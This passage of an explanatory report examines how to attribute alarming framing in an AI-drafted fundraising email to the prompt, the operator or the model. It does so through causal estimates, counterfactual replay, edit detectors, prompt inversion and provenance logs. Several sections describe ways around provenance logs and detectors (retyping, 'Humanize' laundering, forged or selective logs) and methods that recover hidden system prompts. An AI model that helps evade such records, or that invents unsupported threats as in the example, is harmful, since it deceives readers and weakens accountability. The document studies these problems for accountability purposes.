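Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of an effect's rate as the threshold for legal responsibility. When a cause more than doubles that rate, the probability of necessity is above 50 percent, or "more probable than not". Model B narrowly passes this test, at 2.3 times. The rule can miss real causes, because the probability can exceed 50 percent even when the rate less than doubles, if the cause sometimes prevents the effect (*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, 2025).

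A researcher needs many drafts to use such a threshold. With 100 drafts for each prompt, the 95 percent confidence interval for model B's lower bound runs from about 41 to 69 percent. With 1,000, it narrows to about 52 to 61 percent.

The drafts should also use this email's own notes. Suppose the 30 and 70 percent were averages over many campaigns, half of which had notes quoting a frightened nurse. The instruction might raise the rate from 60 to 80 percent when the notes include the quotation, and from 0 to 60 percent when they don't. The averages would still be 30 and 70 percent, but the lower bound would be 25 percent for an email with the quotation in its notes and 100 percent for one without it.

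The answer also depends on what counts as the effect, so a reporter who asks where a phrase came from should get a different answer from one who asks why the email was frightening. If the exact phrase "will die waiting" appeared in 1 of every 1,000 neutral drafts and 20 of every 1,000 urgent ones, the probability that the instruction was necessary for the phrase would be at least 95 percent, even though the probability for fear appeals in general could be as low as 57 percent.

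The same calculation works for the choice of model. Replacing B with A while keeping "make it urgent" lowers the rate from 70 to 60 percent, so the lower bound for the choice of B is 14 percent. The upper bound is 57 percent. "No prevention" is hard to defend here, because two models may well use fear appeals on different draws. The probabilities for the instruction and the model need not add up to 100 percent, since an email may have needed both or neither.

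### Replaying the same random draw

The probability of necessity is an average over many draws. If the writing tool saved its random numbers, a researcher can also study the single draw that produced the email. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampling method called Gumbel-max. For each possible next token, the software takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, how often each token is picked matches its probability.

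The random numbers don't depend on the prompt, so the researcher can keep them, change the prompt and see which token the model generates. Suppose only "die" and "face" can follow "families will". With "make it urgent" in the prompt, each has a probability of 50 percent. Without it, "die" has a probability of 30 percent and "face" 70 percent.

| Word | Random number | Total with "make it urgent" | Total without it |
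|---|---|---|---|
| "die" | 0.90 | −0.69 + 0.90 = 0.21 | −1.20 + 0.90 = −0.30 |
| "face" | 0.20 | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 |

On this draw, the model produces "die" with the instruction and "face" without it, so the instruction was necessary for "die". If the random number for "die" had been 1.50, the model would have produced "die" with or without the instruction.

With only two words to choose from, any draw that gives "die" when its probability is 30 percent also gives it when its probability is 50 percent. "No prevention" therefore holds, and the instruction was necessary in (50 − 30) ÷ 50, or 40 percent, of the draws that produced "die". With a full vocabulary, Gumbel-max has a weaker property called counterfactual stability, which means that the original word stays unless another word's probability has risen relative to its own. This property helps less across a whole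 email, because once one word changes, the model chooses every later word based on different preceding text.

Chatzi and colleagues ran the method on two small open models with almost no overhead, because the software only has to store the state of its random number generator at each token. However, many tools sample only from the most likely tokens, and the stability property may not hold when they do.

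If nobody saved the random numbers used to generate a text, a researcher can estimate them from the text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw a set of random numbers that could have produced an observed text, then use it to regenerate the text with a changed model. Many sets fit the same text, so the result is a range of alternative texts.

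They also explain why the probabilities alone can't identify the alternative text. Suppose a sampler draws one number between 0 and 100. With the instruction, it writes "die" if the number is below 50, and without the instruction, it writes "die" if the number is above 70. "Die" then appears 50 percent of the time with the instruction and 30 percent without it, but never on the same draw, so the instruction was necessary every time "die" appeared with it. Under Gumbel-max, the same probabilities would make the instruction necessary in 40 percent of those cases. If a tool samples differently, an answer based on Gumbel-max therefore depends partly on that assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the assumption mainly by its long use in research on how people make decisions.

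Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that these methods always favour the words the model actually produced, whatever those words would mean in the new context. In their example, a model playing a text game picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In the changed game, option 2 is to face a lion. Keeping the same random numbers makes option 2 more likely, so a model that played cautiously in the original game becomes more likely to play recklessly in the changed one.

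Replaying the hospital email could mislead in a similar way. A replay without "make it urgent" might keep the word "die" but use it in "don't let our hospital die", which doesn't threaten anyone. It might also replace "will die waiting" with "may not survive the journey", which is still frightening without the word. The replay's tendency to keep the original words also affects the verdict. In the two-word example, a fresh draft without the instruction avoids "die" 70 percent of the time, but a replay of a draw that produced "die" avoids it only 40 percent of the time.

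Pona and colleagues carry over the meaning of the original text instead of its words. For the game, they would record that the player was cautious and make cautious choices more likely in the new setting. For the email, the category could be "contains a fear appeal". The method only requires querying the model, and in their tests it kept meanings more consistent than replaying the words did. But someone has to choose the categories and decide which texts belong in them.

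### Deleting the prompt piece by piece

Often nobody suspects a particular instruction, so the researcher can delete each part of the prompt in turn and measure how much less likely the email becomes. This is one form of context attribution. It has trouble when either of two parts would have been enough to produce the framing. In this invented example, "make it urgent" and the nurse's remark that people are going to die waiting could each have made the email urgent.

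| What the prompt contains | Chance that the email predicts deaths |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Only "make it urgent" | 50% |
| Only the nurse's remark | 55% |
| Both | 60% |

Deleting both the instruction and the remark from the full prompt lowers the chance by 58 points. Deleting just the instruction lowers it by 5 points, and deleting just the remark lowers it by 10, so neither seems to matter much when they are deleted one at a time.

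Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by averaging each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. The instruction adds 48 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the remark, an average of 26.5. The remark adds 53 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after the instruction, an average of 31.5. The averages sum to the full 58 points, but dividing the points this way is only a convention, like the earlier split between model and prompt.

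Each added part doubles the number of possible prompts. A prompt of ten sentences has 1,024 versions, and 100 drafts of each would mean more than 100,000 emails. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) tested all 8,192 combinations of its prompt parts, but the task was to complete "3+2=". The separate effects of the parts explained 72 percent of the variation in one model's performance and 77 percent in the other's. Wrong worked examples lowered both models' performance, while instructions meant to help or to mislead had inconsistent effects. If instructions are that unpredictable in arithmetic, a researcher shouldn't assume that "make it urgent" had its obvious effect on an email.

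ContextCite, a widely used tool, saves effort by deleting random combinations of parts. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts how likely the response is given the parts that remain, and each part's weight is its score.

All these methods have difficulty when the model would have written the phrase anyway. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this with ContextCite and three other methods. They trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with six supporting passages, three from those documents and three from documents the models had never seen. The methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after the training, with agreement between the two rankings of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

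Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to tell which passages the model had already learned. The best score was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. A low score for a passage can therefore mean that it was irrelevant, or that it was relevant but the model had already learned its content in training.

Whether this is a failure depends on the question. If the model would have predicted deaths without the notes, they were not necessary for the prediction, and a low score is correct. But a low score doesn't mean that the notes didn't support the prediction. For example, a doctor's estimate of extra deaths in the notes might score close to zero because model B often predicts deaths anyway, yet the estimate could be the reason that "will die waiting" is not an exaggeration.

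### Measuring how much the person contributed

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, ask what share of a text's information came from the person. In information theory, the less likely a text is, the more information it carries. If *y* is the text and p(*y*) is the probability that the model would write it with no prompt, its information is

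I(*y*) = −log₂ p(*y*)

measured in bits. A text with a probability of 1 in 8 carries 3 bits. If *x* is the person's input, I(*y*|*x*) is the information that remains once the model has that input. The difference between the two, I(*x*;*y*), is the information that the input accounts for. The human contribution is its share of the total:

φ = I(*x*;*y*) ÷ I(*y*)

Suppose the hospital email carries 600 bits with no prompt and 150 bits once the model has the worker's notes and instructions. The worker's input accounts for the other 450 bits, so φ is 450 ÷ 600, or 75 percent.

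Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The measure was highest when the person supplied a full text to polish, and fell as the input shrank to a summary, then a title, then only a subject. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the measure on 95.93 percent of them. That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used only pairs that the measure had scored at least 0.1 apart and told the annotators to judge human contribution as a share of information. The annotators did not judge who was responsible for the tone.

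The measure can understate the effect of an instruction that changes the whole tone. Suppose the worker first sent only the notes, and the final email would have carried 160 bits given those notes. The worker then added one word, "scarier", which lowered the figure to 150 and raised φ from 73.3 to 75 percent. A drop of 10 bits means that the word made this exact email 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. By the earlier formula, the word was necessary for this exact email with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, even though it raised φ by less than 2 percentage points.

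A short instruction can carry only a little information. If "scarier" is one of about 1,000 equally likely words that a worker might have added, an email can be at most about 1,000 times as likely with that word as it is on average across all of them. The word can therefore carry at most about 10 bits of information about the email, however much it changes the text.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar test. They added instructions such as "Generate in a vivid story-telling style" to requests for news articles, and the scores hardly changed. They count this as a strength because they want to measure content, not wording, but it is a serious weakness for tracing persuasive framing.

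The measure also counts everything in the input as the person's contribution, so the worker would get credit for the nurse's remark and for a draft pasted in from another AI. The same prompt gets a lower score when the operator raises the temperature, because more of the text comes from chance. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and φ doesn't measure blame either.

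The researchers also offer a version for texts whose prompt is unknown. It estimates the least a person must have contributed for the model to plausibly write the text. They set a limit on how surprising each token can be, on average, given a suitable prompt. If the limit is 1 bit and the email has 200 tokens, at most 200 of its 600 bits can remain unexplained, so a person must have supplied at least 400 bits, or 67 percent.

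This minimum matched the annotators' choices on 92.87 percent of the same pairs. The minimum is high for texts full of details a model could not guess, such as the name of a local bus route, and low for predictable texts. Stock fundraising phrases are predictable, so an alarming email made of them would get a low minimum even if the worker had typed every word and asked the model only to fix the commas.

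### When only the finished text survives

Many prompts can lead to the same text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, where "3-1" and "1+1" both produce "2". The hospital email could have come from an instruction to "make it scarier", from notes that quote the nurse, or from a finished draft that only needed its spelling corrected.

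The text can make some of these explanations more likely than others, but only when combined with what is known about how people use the tool. Suppose the email came from model B and half of all workers ask for urgency. If the email contains a fear appeal, the chance that the worker asked for urgency is 70 ÷ (70 + 30), or 70 percent. If only one worker in ten asks for urgency, the chance for the same email falls to about 21 percent.

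Even if the worker asked for urgency, the text might have contained a fear appeal anyway. If half of workers ask for urgency and the instruction never prevents a fear appeal, the chance that this worker asked and that the instruction caused the fear appeal is 70 percent of 57 percent, or 40 percent.

### What detectors of AI editing can establish

Detectors can often identify text that a model has edited. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested EditLens, which scores how heavily AI has edited a text, on writing from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and scientific abstracts. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pair of texts in the right order, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

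| Detector | Human or AI-edited? | AI-edited or fully AI-written? |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens (larger version) | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Simple classifier using 14 features of style | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.99 |

EditLens detected 91 percent of AI-edited texts when set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human-written ones. If 200 of 1,000 campaign emails were AI-edited and the rest human-written, it would correctly flag 182 and wrongly flag 40, so 18 percent of the flagged emails would be human-written. These error rates may differ for campaign emails, since the test included none and used only three open models for the editing.

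Knowing whether a text was edited or fully written by AI helps somewhat in tracing a phrase. A phrase in an edited text could have come from the original draft. A fully AI-written text had no draft, but the phrase could still have come from notes given to the model.

*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates which words a model edited and how heavily. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, its detector scores the edited one higher 88.5 percent of the time. It also sorts whole texts into human, AI-edited and AI-written with a macro-F1 of 0.916 out of 1. Its estimates of how much a word changed are much weaker. For replaced words, the correlation between estimated and actual change is only 0.384.

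The detector may miss some changes in framing. It learns to rate an edit as heavy when the new word differs a lot in meaning from the old one in context, so it would probably rate a change from "may die" to "will die" as light. It also can't mark deletions, because a deleted word leaves nothing in the text to mark. It would therefore miss the change if the model dropped "according to one nurse", or the sentence about the hospital losing its surgeons, from the email.

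Even if MixDetect marked "will die waiting" as heavily edited, the worker could still have asked for the edit.

### Recovering the prompt from the text

Some researchers try to reconstruct the prompt itself. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict each token from the ones after it. The method needs only one response. On text from the small model it was trained to reverse, the reconstructed prompts had an exact-match score of 64.8 out of 100. On text from a different model, the score fell to 17. The reconstructions kept most of the meaning in both cases, with similarity scores of 86 and 84. The prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, far shorter than a campaign's notes.

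Exact recovery was rarer in the tests by Ye and colleagues, who had full access to the model's weights. From a single response, they recovered 10.4 percent of user prompts word for word. On an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the rate was about 1 to 6 percent, depending on the model. The exact recovery rate for system prompts was 0.4 percent, even with several responses. An AI judge gave higher scores, 74 out of 100 for the recovered user prompts and 94 for the system prompts.

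Recovering a prompt's general meaning doesn't help much with explaining framing. "Write a fundraising email about the hospital closure" and "write a scarier fundraising email about the hospital closure" mean nearly the same thing, so a reconstructed prompt could score very well and still omit "scarier". It could also add the word wrongly. A system trained on many alarming emails that were written in response to requests for alarm will tend to infer such a request, even when the model wrote the email that way by default. And if a colleague edited the draft before it was sent, the system would be working from a text the model never produced.

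Prompt recovery improves greatly with information from inside the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) used the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, and in one test raised exact recovery from 17 to 60 percent. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports perfect recovery of 20-token prompts from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, a much older model. A sent email contains neither the probabilities nor the internal states. An operator that could save them could save the prompt instead, which takes far less space and needs no reconstruction.

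## Logs that record who asked for what

A provenance log is a record of the requests, AI outputs and human edits that produced a text. If the campaign had kept one for the hospital email, it could answer the reporter's question without reconstructing the prompt or relying on staff members' poor memory for where their ideas came from. The finished document rarely contains such a record. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) describes an editor in which an AI suggestion appears in grey until the writer accepts it, then turns black and looks the same as the writer's own words.

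### What a log has to contain

| What the log contains | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, notes and any draft | Whether someone asked for the framing, or the notes already contained it |
| The system prompt | Whether the framing came from the operator's hidden instruction or the model's default |
| The model version and settings | Whether the same prompt would produce the framing again, or would do so without one instruction |
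| Every output, including rejected ones | Whether the writer picked an unusually alarming draft |
| Each later edit, and who made it | Whether a person added or strengthened the phrase afterwards |

The log needs to record the instructions word for word. A summary such as "the worker asked for a stronger version" could describe either "make it urgent" or "say that people will die", and the worker asked for the threat only in the second case.

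The log has to include every suggestion that appeared on the screen, including the rejected ones, which software can easily discard. If the log kept only the chosen draft, it would look as if the model had written the threat at the first attempt, even if the worker had picked it from twenty drafts. Writers can also get ideas from suggestions they reject.

A product name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough to identify the model. Developers can change a model considerably without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The settings matter because a higher temperature can produce more exaggeration from the same prompt.

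Even a complete log of how one email was written may miss some of the model's influence, because the model's suggestions in an earlier session may have led the worker to ask for a warning about deaths. Only the log of that earlier session would show the model's part in the request.

### How Reactant records a request

Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, presents Reactant, an open-source plug-in for AI agents that edit files directly, such as Claude Code and Codex. In an ordinary chat, one prompt may ask for several changes, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which part of the prompt led to which change. Reactant handles and records each request separately:

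1. The author types a request into the document beside the passage, for example an "edit" tag with the instruction "shorten", and tells the agent to carry it out. Special brackets can limit the edit to certain words or protect words from any change.
2. Reactant compares the document with the last version it recorded. It stores any difference as an "unbound" change, meaning one that happened outside Reactant, such as when someone typed or pasted text.
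3. Reactant saves the document as it stands, and the agent makes its changes in a copy.
4. The agent submits a list of its edits. It declares each one as an addition, a deletion or a transformation of old wording into new, and gives the exact position of the text before and after.
5. Reactant checks the list against both versions. The text has to be where the agent says it is, and the declared edits have to turn the old version into the new one exactly.
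6. If the list passes, Reactant stores it with the request and both versions.

In Xiao's example, an agent proofreads "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday." It declares that it changed "recieved" to "received", added a missing "the" and deleted a repeated one. If it had not declared the deletion, the check would have failed, because the other edits alone would not have produced the corrected sentence.

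The declared links connect each word to its earlier versions, even after several rounds of rewording. An author can click a word to see the request that introduced it, or trace a whole passage through its earlier wordings.

Xiao used Reactant to help write the paper and demonstrates the tool on the paper's introduction. Clicking "faster" in the phrase "faster editing" opens a request to remove the name of a cited paper and explain how the point fits earlier research. That request doesn't mention speed, so the agent added the word, perhaps from the research it was citing. If "die" in the hospital email led back to "make it urgent", a reader of the log could see that the worker had asked for urgency and the agent had added the mention of death.

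### What "verified" does not cover

Xiao calls these records verified, but the check only tests whether the agent's list of changes fits the two saved versions. It doesn't test the agent's claims about which old wording each new phrase came from. Suppose an agent replaces "face longer journeys" with "die waiting". It could declare the new phrase a transformation of the old one, or declare a deletion and an unrelated addition. Both lists would pass because they produce the same sentence. But the threat would look like a stronger version of a true statement about travel under the first list, and like a new claim under the second.

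The check also doesn't establish that the agent understood the request, that the new text is accurate, or why the agent chose a phrase. Rerunning the request without "make it urgent" would give evidence about why, but Reactant's record may not contain everything needed for a rerun. The record includes the model's name where available, but the paper doesn't list the system prompt among the record's contents. The record identifies the files the agent read by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of the campaign's notes is the right one, but it can't be used to recover lost notes.

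Unbound changes leave another gap, because Reactant shows what changed but not whether someone typed the new text or pasted it from another chatbot. In the history of the paper's introduction, 23 of the 62 recorded states were unbound, 38 followed a request and one was the starting text.

Three of Xiao's colleagues, all experienced academics, used Reactant for more than four months and made at least 100 requests each. One of them traced a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student to an overly vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change a second file. Another usually asked an AI agent to explain from the records why a sentence had been written a certain way, then checked its answer against the history. Xiao did not run a formal study, so it is unclear how well campaign staff could use the records to trace wording in the same way.

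### Four other tools

Other tools record more familiar ways of writing with AI. *The Hallmark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) presents HaLLMark, a text editor with a GPT-4 panel beside it. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) describes adding marks to a finished text, such as strips of masking tape over AI passages, that readers can click to see how the text developed. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing platform that issues a signed certificate for each session. Grammarly's *About Authorship* explains Authorship, a commercial feature for Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Grammarly's own editor.

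| Tool | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| HaLLMark | Prompts and responses in its own panel, linked to the text pasted from them | AI influence on reworded text, unless the writer marks it |
| DraftMarks | The prompt and full AI output behind each passage, including discarded output | When each request was made, and where pasted text came from |
| Humanly | Typing, deletions, pastes, AI requests, and when the writer leaves the page | Anything the writer does outside Humanly |
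| Grammarly Authorship | Typing, deletions, AI prompts, and the source of pasted text where it can identify one | The source of text pasted from places it can't access, such as a private browser window |

The published descriptions of these tools do not list the operator's system prompt among the things they record.

Hoque and colleagues had 13 creative writers write one story with HaLLMark and another with an ordinary chat panel. Unedited AI text made up 3.48 percent of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.66 percent of the others, although the writers sent about as many prompts in both conditions. The HaLLMark stories may still contain as many of the AI's ideas, because HaLLMark counts AI wording as the writer's once the writer has changed it, and one participant said the highlighting encouraged them to modify the AI's text. Writers could mark reworded passages as influenced by AI,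 and did so for about 3 percent of the text, but they could only mark influence they noticed.

A chat log can be hard to interpret even when it is available. Siddiqui and colleagues gave 70 people an essay that someone had written with ChatGPT. Half saw it in DraftMarks, and half saw the chat log beside the essay, with the AI's sentences highlighted. The DraftMarks group answered an average of 4.29 out of 7 questions correctly, and the chat-log group answered 2.86. Yet the chat-log group was almost as confident in its assessment of the essay (5.27 out of 7, compared with 5.81). A reporter who received only the campaign's chat transcript could easily form a confident but wrong account of the email.

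Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles. Those who reviewed certificates rated them 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trustworthiness. Writers averaged 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording. The reviewers liked this kind of evidence, but the survey did not test whether they drew the right conclusions from it.

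The evidence here on Grammarly Authorship comes from individual trials. In Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship*, a reviewer found that the tool correctly identified typed and AI-generated text. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills, a college writing teacher, reports that it wrongly marked dictated text as pasted.

### The hospital email in DraftMarks

Suppose the campaign worker gives the AI the notes, types "make it urgent", and receives a paragraph saying that families "may die waiting". The worker changes "may" to "will". A colleague then fixes the donation link.

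DraftMarks would store the instruction and notes along with the AI's complete paragraph. It saves a new version only when someone inserts or removes a whole AI passage or deletes at least ten characters from one, so changing "may" to "will" would not create a version. But the stored paragraph would still contain "may", and DraftMarks would label "will" as human text. The log would therefore show that the AI wrote the threat after a request for urgency and that a person then made it sound certain.

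DraftMarks labels text only as human or AI, so it can't distinguish the worker from the colleague. It also treats text pasted from outside the application as AI-generated, so it would have mislabeled the nurse's remark, "people are going to die waiting," if the worker had pasted it straight into the email from a text message.

A researcher would still have to rerun the prompt without "make it urgent" to find out whether that phrase was necessary for the threat. DraftMarks attaches the author type, prompt and AI output to each passage, but not the model version, settings or system prompt, so the researcher would have to get those from the operator.

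The log would not show why someone changed "may" to "will" either. Siddiqui and colleagues have added a feature that lets writers attach reasons to their decisions, but have not yet tested it. A reason recorded during writing would be more credible than one given after a complaint.

### Text from outside the tool

All these tools have trouble with text that comes from elsewhere. Authorship can often identify the website or chatbot that pasted text came from, but it labels text from a private browser window "unknown". It also stores its data separately on each device, so if the colleague opened the email on another computer and typed anything, the worker's earlier writing would appear as "unknown" there.

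Retyping AI text is another way around the log. In a guide for schools, Grammarly (2024) said that Authorship would label such text "typed by a human". According to Brafton's *Can Google Docs Grammarly Actually Tell What Text Is AI-Generated vs Human-Created*, reports now have a category for unnatural typing patterns. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes another loophole, in which students pass AI text through Grammarly's own "Humanize" tool.

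Typing patterns can provide some evidence. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) explains that people who compose a text tend to type differently from people who copy one out. Humanly has a detector for a related problem, an AI agent operating the editor and doing the typing. It caught 17 of 20 such sessions and flagged none of 17 human ones. With so few human sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can also retype a chatbot's text or dictate it, and Humanly would then have no record of the original request.

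### Withheld prompts and retired models

An operator may refuse to disclose its system prompt because competitors could copy it. The user's log would then omit an instruction that may have shaped every draft. As a compromise, the operator could add a hash of the system prompt to each log entry. In a dispute, an independent examiner could hash the prompt the operator handed over and compare the result with the logged hash. A match would show that the operator had not substituted a milder prompt after the complaint, and the prompt would not need to be made public.

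A log also becomes less useful when the provider retires the model. It still shows what the worker asked for and what the model wrote, but nobody can measure how often that model would have written the threat without the instruction. A newer model is a poor substitute because it may behave differently. A campaign can keep its own copy of an open-weight model. For other models, the writing tool could generate a few comparison drafts without the instruction while the worker is writing, but this would cost more and require someone to guess which instructions might later matter.

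### Forged and selective logs

Some tools let writers control the record. HaLLMark lets them edit their history because Hoque and colleagues designed it to help writers reflect on and disclose their AI use, not to enforce rules. Authorship users can leave the replay of their typing out of a shared report. Reactant keeps its history in the author's project folder, so someone who controls the folder could delete the history or try to fake it.

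Humanly protects better against later changes. It digitally signs selected parts of each certificate, and anyone with Humanly's public key can check whether those parts have changed. But a signature can't show that the worker was honest during the session. The worker could get an alarming paragraph from a chatbot on a phone, type it into Humanly, and receive a valid certificate. A campaign could also publish certificates only for the emails that make it look good.

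### Writers' privacy

A detailed log includes sentences the writer decided against and perhaps the name of a confidential source. One participant in the HaLLMark study feared that readers would nitpick the writing. Another did not want to share the summary statistics because readers might reduce the work to a single percentage. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) warns that tools designed for auditing may invite undue scrutiny, and proposes using traces to show writers' creativity instead.

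Monitoring can also change what people do. In *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), showing writers which contributions came from AI made them more aware of its role, but also caused anxiety about their identity and reduced their use of AI. Some writers might move their most awkward requests to a tool that keeps no log, which would make the official record less complete.

The campaign could limit the intrusion by keeping the log private and releasing only the entries about a disputed phrase. But someone independent would need to see the whole log, because otherwise the campaign could leave out the entry in which a manager asked for "something scarier".

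### Who holds the logs now

Most writers don't use a dedicated provenance tool, so the nearest thing to a log is usually the chat history in their account and whatever the AI provider or operator has stored. These records may not last long. In a 2025 explanation of its data practices, OpenAI said it normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations, and content sent through its API, within 30 days. It keeps no prompts or answers for business customers who use its zero-data-retention service. If the worker deleted the chat and the reporter called two months later, OpenAI would normally have nothing to retrieve.

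Grammarly keeps Authorship data on the writer's device until the writer opens a report. It then holds the data on its servers for up to 24 hours, or for 12 months if the writer shares the report. Writers can delete a shared report sooner.

A lawsuit can force a provider to keep logs past its usual deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. CyberInsider's *US Court Orders OpenAI to Preserve All ChatGPT Logs Indefinitely* reports that the plaintiffs argued those chats might show users trying to obtain paywalled or copyrighted news articles. Willison (2025) notes that an October 9 order ended the general duty to preserve new logs, with some exceptions, but logs already saved remained accessible.

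According to *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, in January 2026 another judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A sample like this could show how often users ask for a certain kind of text. It would be much less useful for explaining one campaign's email, because the conversations no longer identify their users.

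### When chat logs revealed the request

In a case from Bellingham, Washington, ChatGPT logs recorded what a user had asked for. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that a city employee asked ChatGPT to write contract requirements that would "favor" a software company called VertexOne. Reporters obtained the logs from the city, not from OpenAI, through a public records request, and the city announced an independent investigation. VertexOne had won the contract with a bid $1 million higher than the second-ranked company's, according to My Bellingham Now.

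The finished requirements could have looked like ordinary technical criteria, but the log showed that the employee had asked for the slant. It did not show the employee's motive, and the mayor said there appeared to be more context than the public records contained. A chat log can't show, for example, what a manager said in person beforehand.

The messages became public because Cascade PBS and KNKX requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen Washington cities. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that most of the conversations were mundane. However, RANGE Media's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* shows that ChatGPT partly wrote a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting grant funding for the Lummi Nation. The Daily Herald's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* reports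 that none of the records the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI. Public records requests cover government bodies, so a reporter could not use one to get a private campaign's chats about the hospital email.

### Why watermarks and labels are not enough

A text watermark is a statistical signal that software adds while a model writes. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* describes a common method, in which the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from a particular set. A detector can later check whether those words appear more often than expected.

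The watermark shows that a watermarked model probably produced the text, but it doesn't contain the prompt. An email written after "make it urgent" and one written after a neutral request would carry the same kind of watermark. The method also works only if the writing tool adds a watermark.

A label such as "written with AI" has the same limitation. It could apply to an email in which the AI only fixed commas and to one that the AI wrote from a single sentence. To distinguish these cases, the label would have to link to the prompts, drafts and edits.

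## Who answers for the framing

A log can show who typed what without settling who is to blame. In the earlier example with two possible causes, the nurse's remark contributed slightly more than the phrase "make it urgent" to the prediction of deaths in the hospital email, but few people would hold the nurse responsible for the email. The nurse told someone about a fear and had no say in how the campaign used it.

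### Why the largest cause may not be the most responsible

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object to methods that divide blame by causal contribution. Under such methods, whoever contributes most to a task tends to get most of the blame when it goes wrong. They propose judging each party partly by what it should have known.

Their framework starts by comparing a choice with an alternative:

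blameworthiness = P(bad outcome with the choice) − P(bad outcome with the alternative)

The score is zero if the choice made the bad outcome no more likely. If every fear appeal counts as a bad outcome, the invented rates in the earlier table can be used to work out some scores. People use fear appeals in 5 percent of neutral emails and model B uses them in 30 percent, so choosing model B over a person to write the email scores 25 points. With "make it urgent" in the request, the rates are 45 and 70 percent, and the score is again 25. Adding that instruction to a request to model B is a separate choice, and it scores 40 because it raises the rate from 30 to 70 percent.

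Qi and colleagues then lower the score if the choice saved effort. That is reasonable when the people who take the risk also benefit. Here the campaign saves an afternoon while its supporters receive a false alarm, so lowering the score is hard to justify.

Under the framework, responsibility for a particular mistake depends on whether the AI asked a person to step in. If it did, the person is responsible for making a mistake that people working alone would also have made. If it did not, the AI and whoever designed the rule for asking are responsible, even if a person would have made the same mistake.

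The framework suits tasks such as grading essays, where the AI handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. A person can read every draft of an email, but a writing tool could still mark sentences that the notes don't support. If it had marked "will die waiting" and the worker had sent the email anyway, the worker would have little excuse. If the tool presents an invented prediction the same way as the campaign's facts, its designers share the responsibility.

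Assigning part of the responsibility to "the AI" is less helpful, because a model can't pay compensation or publish a correction. In practice, a person or an organisation has to take that part.

### The hospital email, with and without a request for fear

Suppose the notes mention only the longer drive to the emergency room, so nothing supports the claim that "families will die waiting". The worker might have told the tool to say that people will die, or might have asked only for a fundraising email.

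The campaign is responsible in both versions. In the first, it requested and published a claim it had no evidence for. In the second, it published a claim without checking it against its own notes. Most people would judge the first more harshly because it was deliberate, though both emails have the same effect on a supporter who gave money because of the warning.

The operator's responsibility depends much more on the request. Suppose the operator of the fundraising tool has instructed the model to "stress what the reader stands to lose". That instruction probably changed nothing in this email if the worker asked for the email to mention deaths, but it may well have produced the threat if the worker didn't. The operator wrote the instruction and could have tested its effects, while the worker couldn't see it. The operator could reply that the instruction was to stress a loss, not invent one,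 and that the model could have stressed the longer drive, which was a real loss. That reply is fair if the operator's tests had shown that the model usually keeps to the notes.

An operator that gave no such instruction is less responsible for the framing, but it still decides whether the tool checks drafts against the notes and which draft the worker sees first.

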